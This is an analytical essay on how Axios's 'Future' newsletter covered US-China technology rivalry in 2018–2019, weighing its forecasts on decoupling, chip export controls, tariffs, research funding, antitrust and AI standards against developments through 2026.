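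Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, worried in Axios' *The great U.S.-China "decoupling" dilemma* (2019) that talk of decoupling could do damage by becoming a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The China Story's *Conscious Decoupling* describes a "technology security dilemma" that gives a reason to take this worry seriously. Each country feels insecure about depending on the other and tries to reduce that dependence, and insecurity on both sides drives them further apart. Future presented the split as already happening and gave little attention to the possibility that governments could choose otherwise.

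### The advantage of being behind

In the rebordering item, the aim was to protect American military superiority. On 8 February 2019, in a lead item for Axios, Kaveh Waddell questioned whether that superiority would last. He suggested that China might benefit from having missed much of the 20th century's technology, an idea he took from Gregory Allen, who called it "the advantage of being behind". Allen had just published the CNAS report on China's AI strategy, based partly on four trips to China in the second half of 2018, when he met senior officials and the heads of military AI research organisations.

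The argument is that success makes a country slow to change. The US had invested heavily in its existing weapons and would keep making small improvements to them, while China, which had less invested, could move straight to armed drones, military robots and AI-powered cybersecurity. Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon strategist, described the "muscle memory" that keeps the Defense Department doing what has worked before. Waddell cited civilian precedents. China had fewer copper telephone lines than the West in the 1980s and adopted mobile phones faster, and it later moved from cash to phone payments without first adopting credit cards widely.

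William Carter, a technology specialist at CSIS, objected that China struggled with data quality, manufacturing, cybersecurity and other essentials, and that its armed forces would resist a technology that upset their established power structures. The second objection is especially damaging, because it means the Chinese military had habits of its own to protect. The phone examples do not help here either, because an army has to retrain its officers and trust the new system under fire, which takes far longer than the afternoon a shopper needs to switch to mobile payment.

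How much a latecomer gains also depends on how easily military AI spreads. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz wrote that if private companies drive the technology, military uses may spread quickly and the first country to develop them will gain little. If commercial AI is hard to adapt for war, he wrote, leaders will keep a larger advantage and countries that fail to adapt will lose more. In his item, Waddell assumed something close to the first case. Carter was right about manufacturing, at least, and Washington later built its policy around China's weakness in making advanced chips.

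### Where the borders went up

In October 2022 the US began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to anywhere in China. A year later it widened the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary, explains that exporters would have to report sales of some chips just below the performance limit. From November 2023 they also needed a licence to supply certain foreign-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, including Chinese ones. Supplying an Alibaba data centre abroad therefore required a licence, even if supplying other companies' data centres in the same country did not.

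The outgoing Biden administration tightened the controls in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls further. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, and would instead judge applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS set strict conditions, requiring an outside laboratory to test every shipment and applicants to list any remote users in China and seven other places.

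Some exporters may have thought that the May 2025 announcement also suspended the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes how BIS corrected this on 31 May 2026. In its guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences if a customer's parent company was Chinese.

One large gap remained, because Chinese companies could rent computing power from foreign data centres without buying chips. Since 19 November 2026, anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" computing as 12 million units of "total processing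 performance". A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between linked sites, and those already serving Chinese customers above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

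The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American-owned users. It followed the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Yet President Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement, expecting to meet Xi, and said that "we're having a very good relationship with China right now", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

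Stein's forecast of barriers has therefore held up well, including the reasoning behind it. Morrison Foerster says the controls since 2022 are meant to limit the computing that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes, which is the dual-use argument. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop others from using sensitive technology to threaten national security. But Stein had talked mainly about keeping Chinese companies out of the American sphere, while the chip rules mostly keep American technology away from Chinese companies. The new barriers also depend more on who owns a company than on where it is located.

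Her forecast of security regulation for American technology companies has been less accurate. Chipmakers and data-centre operators now have the real burden of investigating their customers, but the rules govern whom these companies may supply much more than what American developers may build. The control on model weights came closest to regulating developers, and the November rule formally abolished it. In June 2026 David Edelman, a former White House technology official, noted in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* that the US had no review of models before release. Coons's doubts about Congress were reasonable. The executive branch made the chip rules using powers that Congress had already granted. The House has passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, while the Senate is still considering several tougher measures.

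American and Chinese developers use each other's AI models, so the two countries' technology systems are not closed to each other. Kyle Chan said in the same Brookings discussion that many American developers are "huge fans" of Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to customise, and that Chinese developers love using Anthropic's Claude. Edelman said that some American companies were uneasy about Chinese models but ran them anyway because they cost about 5% as much. He added that European governments worried about depending on either country.

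A separate Chinese system is most likely in chips. Chan thought the controls were slowing Chinese laboratories for now, but had also pushed China to try to reproduce almost the entire semiconductor supply chain at home, which he believed no country had ever done. He doubted that a Huawei chip would match an Nvidia chip, but China might link enough of them to run AI services on a large scale. Edelman asked whether American restrictions had strengthened the nationalists in Beijing who wanted this costly project, and like Rudd he used the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". He added that "we may never know", since Xi would have called for domestic chips anyway.

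### What there is to win

Calling this competition a race implies that it has a defined goal. In July 2019, while LeVine was still editing Future, The Intercept objected that victory over China "remains completely undefined". It asked what the US was supposed to beat China at, and why anyone would want to lead in technology that the Chinese government was using for surveillance and repression. It saw speed as the real danger, because a country in a hurry would not stop to deal with the harm.

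Axios later published a similar criticism in *AI's global race in the dark* (July 2025), which called the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds". Experts did not agree on what it meant for a machine to be smarter than people. Axios also argued that a lead was "largely meaningless" because new methods spread so fast. Supporters of the race named goals including research breakthroughs, control of technical standards and the first "superintelligence", but these are different contests, and a country could lead in research while another controlled the standards.

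Justin Sherman of New America, whom The Intercept criticised as too moderate, wanted to drop the language of an arms race but insisted that AI development still mattered. In 2026, Chan and Edelman similarly rejected "race" as too simple, though neither thought the rivalry was imaginary. Edelman thought American politicians often used the word to justify policies after the fact, but he also said that competition was more deeply built into Chinese policy.

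Chan gave the example of cyber security. If China were first to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which is known for finding security flaws, it could test the model on American defences before the US had an equivalent. A lead of a few months would then matter, even if it meant little for the economy. Edelman was more worried about a military accident, such as one involving a downed plane or an anti-aircraft system that used AI. Commanders would have less time to find out what had happened and talk to the other side. Having the better model would not remove that danger, and he called for talks like those Washington and Moscow held for decades about avoiding nuclear war.

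## What the coverage said was at stake for American policy

Eight issues of Future that dealt with American policy, from March 2018 to July 2019, covered tariffs, research budgets, antitrust law and technical standards, but not talks between the American and Chinese militaries. Most of the people quoted thought Washington was doing too little or had not thought through what it was doing.

### Technology secrets and supply chains

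Western companies had complained for decades that China made them hand over trade secrets and source code in exchange for access to its market. On 21 March 2018, Axios reported that President Trump was about to respond with tariffs. Beijing was drawing up a list of American goods to penalise in turn, including soybeans, sorghum and live hogs. Mary Lovely, an economist at Syracuse University, said that China wanted the technology to keep its economy growing, and needed growth for political stability. If she was right, tariffs were unlikely to change Chinese policy unless they threatened growth more than giving up the technology would.

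Josh Kallmer of the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology lobby group, wanted the US to act together with Europe and Japan. James Andrew Lewis of CSIS suggested applying China's own terms to Chinese companies, saying, "The Chinese do fear reciprocity." Under his proposal, Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, would have to form a joint venture with an American company and transfer its source code before doing business in the US.

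Lewis's idea is open to a strong objection, which the newsletter did not raise. A country that makes such demands can hardly ask others to forbid them, and American companies own a great deal of valuable code. A year later Intel (2019) urged the government to avoid making companies hand over source code, algorithms or encryption keys as a condition of doing business. Washington chose to exclude Huawei instead. In May 2019 Trump signed an order that effectively barred American companies from dealing with it. Google, Intel and Qualcomm were among those that stopped or said they would, according to Axios' *For Trump, a China trade war election* (2019).

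Winning allies' cooperation proved slow. In Axios' *Trump's Chinese divorce problem* (2018), Richard McGregor of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warned that Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had close economic ties to China, and that many might side with China if Washington made them choose. By June 2019 only two large allies had agreed to ban Huawei, though one of them was Japan. Britain followed in 2020, and the Biden administration kept pressing others to exclude Huawei from their 5G networks, as GZERO Media's *US-China tech "Cold War" is on* describes.

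The Trump administration also wanted to push manufacturing out of China, but Erica Pandey doubted that it could. She wrote in the Axios issue of 25 September 2018 that few American companies seemed likely to leave, because China had trained workers and quick routes from factory to port, while rival countries often had dirt roads and inexperienced workers. Lewis added that Beijing could threaten a foreign company's access to the Chinese market. Pandey's two counter-examples were weak. Feng Tay, a Taiwanese shoe manufacturer that supplies Nike, had stopped expanding in China more than ten years earlier, so tariffs cannot have been the reason. Foxconn, which makes iPhones, had so far only promised to bring some production to Wisconsin.

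Pandey's doubts were mostly justified. Huang and Slosberg (2023), in *China's Response to the U.S. Trade War*, found that Trump's tariffs reduced China's share of American trade but not the trade deficit between the two countries. Nor had the restrictions weakened China's economy, partly because it developed other markets. On the original complaint about trade secrets, the US got a promise. In the deal that paused the trade war at the turn of 2020, China undertook to protect intellectual property better, according to GZERO Media's *What would the US de-coupling with China really look like?*

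The tariff war of 2025 turned into a contest over supplies. Foreign Press' *How the US-China Race Shifted from Tariffs to Chokepoints* summarises research by Evan Medeiros of Georgetown University, who calls the new phase a "race for leverage", in which each country looks for weak points in the other's supply of rare earths, semiconductors and other technology. The Axios issue of 22 May 2019 had reported an early sign of this, a veiled threat by Xi to cut off American supplies of rare earth metals.

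### Research money, open data and chips

Kaveh Waddell reported on what the US might do to strengthen its AI research. In September 2018 he covered a report by two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Will Hurd and the Democrat Robin Kelly, who thought China's rise should shock Washington into action. Waddell listed four recommendations: more research money, publication of government data sets, standards for measuring AI's progress and dangers, and more "Grand Challenges", the prize competitions run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) gave the example of the contest for self-driving cars. No vehicle got further than 7.5 miles in the first year, but 18 months later five teams completed a 132-mile desert course.

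In Axios' *Sounding an AI alarm in Congress over China* (2018), William Carter of CSIS objected that the report did not say where the research money should go. He would have spent it on basic research, which companies often neglect, and on reducing AI's possible harms. Hurd and Kelly also did not say how much to spend, asking only for "a steady increase". Waddell's list left out a good deal of the report, including its longest part, which is about jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use, and its recommendation that public agencies use algorithms that can be inspected for important decisions about people. Someone who read only the newsletter would have thought the report was a plan to compete with China.

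Trump signed an executive order on AI on 11 February 2019. He told agencies to make AI a research priority, look for data they could share and plan for technical standards. This took up three of the four recommendations in some form. But he provided no new money, and told agencies to budget an "appropriate" amount, "subject to the availability of appropriations" (Federal Register, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

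An administration official told Axios that funding was a matter for Congress. Carter answered that the White House could move existing money, as it was trying to do for a border wall. But Gregory Allen of CNAS called the order "great news" because it required agencies to say what they would do and what they needed. That had some value because most civilian agencies did not mention AI in their budget requests, so nobody could say how much the government as a whole was spending on it.

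The newsletter presented Trump's order as a response to Made in China 2025, Beijing's 2015 plan for advanced industries. The order does not name China and refers only to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Waddell (2019) had expected this in *Trump to lay out an AI plan*.

In the Axios issue of 6 March 2019, Waddell reported that Intel wanted a national strategy to include more federal research money. The company's priority, though, was for the government to open up federal data, including health data from the Veterans Administration, to offset China's data advantage. David Hoffman, Intel's privacy chief, argued that a national privacy law would make other countries more willing to share data with the US. Naveen Rao, its head of AI, warned that Chinese chipmakers would pose a threat within two to five years, depending on the type of chip.

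Intel had an obvious interest in all this because it sold chips for AI, and it even wanted the government to make its own agencies adopt AI. Its agreement with Hurd and Kelly is also less impressive than it looks, because the two witnesses they cited on both the need for more research money and the benefits of open data worked for Intel and Nvidia.

The five years in Rao's forecast ended in March 2024, but Chinese AI chips still trailed Nvidia's in 2026. No one can know how far they would have got without American export controls. Rao was right that chips were important, and in 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry. Open government data, Intel's first priority, never became central to the competition.

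A broader strategy was slow to appear. In November 2019, a commission that Congress had created to study AI and national security still could not agree on how far American companies should work with foreign partners, or whether to exclude some foreign students. In Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* (2019), Carter complained that Washington kept saying the right things but was doing "not a hell of a lot". *Congress pushes piecemeal AI bills, two lawmakers press cohesive strategy* (2020) reported the following July that Martijn Rasser of CNAS was still waiting for the national strategy that Hurd and Kelly had promised.

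The commission's 2021 report recommended more research money and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Pentagon's AI budget request then rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the research firm Bloomberg Government had counted about $1.9 billion of Pentagon AI research in 2019. The two figures must measure different things, so any claim about the growth in spending is hard to check.

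### The politics of a hard line

Tariffs and bans had more political support than research budgets. The Axios issue of 3 December 2018 reported that Trump's hard line on China had won over the foreign policy establishment, which opposed him on most other subjects. Orville Schell of the Asia Society credited him with "a strange animal insight", and Winston Lord, a former ambassador to Beijing, said the Chinese "respect firmness and exploit the lack of it".

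Much of the item's evidence came from the launch of a single report by a group of Asia specialists for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. One of the group's main worries was Chinese influence on Western politics and universities. But the agreement extended beyond that group, and CNAS's *In an Era of Divided Government, China Can Unite* (2018) found "far more agreement than discord" between the parties on China. Support for Trump also had limits, since Lord and the historian Sulmaan Khan both feared that a miscalculation could turn a trade dispute into a war.

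LeVine (2019), in *For Trump, a China Trade War Election*, considered what this meant for the 2020 presidential campaign. A trade association's reprint confirms that he wrote it. The half a dozen economists and other experts he asked all thought a trade war or cold war would probably last until the election or beyond. Adam Posen of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, expected Democratic candidates to attack Trump for being too soft. Four months later, Chandler and Barrett (2019), in *Do U.S. Democrats Have a Better China Strategy?*, wrote that leading Democrats seemed "frantic" to look just as hawkish.

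The experts were less successful at predicting what would happen with the tariffs. Gary Hufbauer, Posen's colleague, had described a truce through the election as the best case, which is close to what happened. In September 2020, Lovely said in Maxwell School's *Lovely comments on US-China tech war in Axios article* (2020) that the administration was combining harsh words with much softer actions because it wanted China to keep buying American goods. She also doubted that technology was the big issue for the election. Axios' *The 2020 trade war president* (2019) had noted that wartime leaders rarely lose re-election, but Trump lost.

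Carter thought hostility toward China made good AI policy harder to achieve. "Being mean to China is an easy political sell," he told Axios in November 2019. A politician could win approval by attacking Beijing without funding research or writing clear regulations.

### Big Tech and the China argument

In June 2019 the US government was preparing to investigate its largest technology companies for abusing their market power. The Axios issue of 12 June, "The clash of two troubles", argued that this could conflict with the contest against China, because the US "arguably needs" Google, Facebook and the rest to lead in AI and quantum computing. Christopher Johnson, a former CIA analyst at CSIS, thought it strange that Congress wanted to break up these companies just as it was taking on China. In the longer version, Axios' *The clash of two troubles* (2019), he said pressure for quarterly profits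 already held American companies back, and officials should hesitate before "kneecapping them still further".

The item gave the economic case for antitrust action one sentence. The government's antitrust chief had pointed out that Standard Oil was once innovative too, before it became an "entrenched monopolist" and the government broke it up in 1911. This is a good reply to Johnson, because a dominant company has less reason to innovate and can keep out the newcomers who would. Protecting it may therefore weaken the country in the long run. The item quoted nobody else who favoured antitrust action. In March the newsletter had given more space to Amy Webb, a professor at New York University, who told Axios that breaking up the companies was "totally impractical" and wanted an international body to police them instead.

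Webb named Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple as the American companies that dominated AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have since built many of the strongest American models, were not among them. Their success supports the antitrust side, because newcomers did much of the work that Johnson expected from the established companies. But they needed Big Tech's money, including $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI, according to Transformer. The government sued Google and Facebook in 2020 and restricted chip exports to China in 2022, so it pursued both policies at once.

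Technology companies have cited competition with China to oppose many kinds of regulation. Transformer traces this back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, citing the rivalry in support of every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules.

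Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped President Biden's chip policy. It accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere.

Companies draw different conclusions from the rivalry. At a 2025 conference described in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan measured success by market share, which favours selling American products widely, including in China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that selling advanced chips there was "mortgaging our future as a country". Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety. Navrina Singh of Credo AI, which sells AI oversight tools, said America would fail if customers did not trust its systems.

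Axios called the race an "all-purpose card" that could support almost any position. The need to beat China therefore doesn't show whether a particular rule is a good idea. Johnson's 2019 argument had the same weakness, since he offered no evidence that breaking up a company would slow its research. By May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves supporting an Illinois bill to require safety reports from AI developers, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that similar laws in several large states would amount to a national standard.

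### Who sets the standards

Technical standards let different companies' products work together, and a company whose patented technology becomes part of a standard can collect royalties, as Qualcomm does in wireless communications. In the Axios issue of 10 July 2019, Waddell reported that China wanted to shape the standards for AI after having had little say in those for the early internet. In 2018 China published a detailed report on the subject and hosted the first major international meeting on AI standards, where its delegates won good positions on the planning groups. Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks thought this could give China influence over ethical norms as well.

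The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had just responded with a plan, required by Trump's executive order, to develop measures of accuracy, bias and trustworthiness with companies and universities. Waddell warned that the competing efforts could leave the US, Europe and China with different rules, at least for a time, though he expected them to compromise eventually. He had reported in Axios that 42 countries had already adopted AI principles from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in May 2019, but only monitoring and peer pressure would enforce them.

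The July item treated technical standards and ethical norms as parts of one prize, but they work differently. A patent in a widely used standard earns money directly, while a committee's definition of "fairness" has little effect until a government or a large customer requires it.

American officials later used "standard" more loosely. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer. On that view, sales of American technology matter more than standards committees. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. Yet in May 2026 he said the US and China would establish a protocol on AI safety, which he thought possible only because America was ahead, Axios reported. Lehane proposed a global system of AI governance that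 could include China.

Talk of winning may make such cooperation harder. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance". According to Transformer, Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant said this language made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### Remedies and experts

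Federal research money comes up as a remedy in three of the eight issues, and open government data in two. Mentions of joint action with allies run a sentence or two. The coverage barely mentions agreements with China about AI safety or domestic rules on privacy and bias, although Hurd and Kelly had recommended some such rules. The omission of workers is more surprising, because the newsletter began as Future of Work. Both the Hurd–Kelly report and Intel's paper discussed retraining at length, but Waddell left it out of his item on the report and gave it two words in his item on the paper.

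Specialists from CSIS appear in four of the eight issues, more than from any other organisation. They did not all favour confrontation. Lewis wanted reciprocity but told Axios that the US could not repeat the Cold War's division of industry, and Carter criticised attacks on China as a substitute for policy. Most of the others quoted on China were former officials, economists, or people from think tanks and the technology industry. The items on China quote no trade unionists, consumer advocates or people who worked in China.

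Eight issues are a small sample of a newsletter that came out at least twice a week, and other issues may have quoted a wider range of people. LeVine had interviewed Chinese shopkeepers and company staff about their businesses on his trip in June 2018, but American policy hardly came up.
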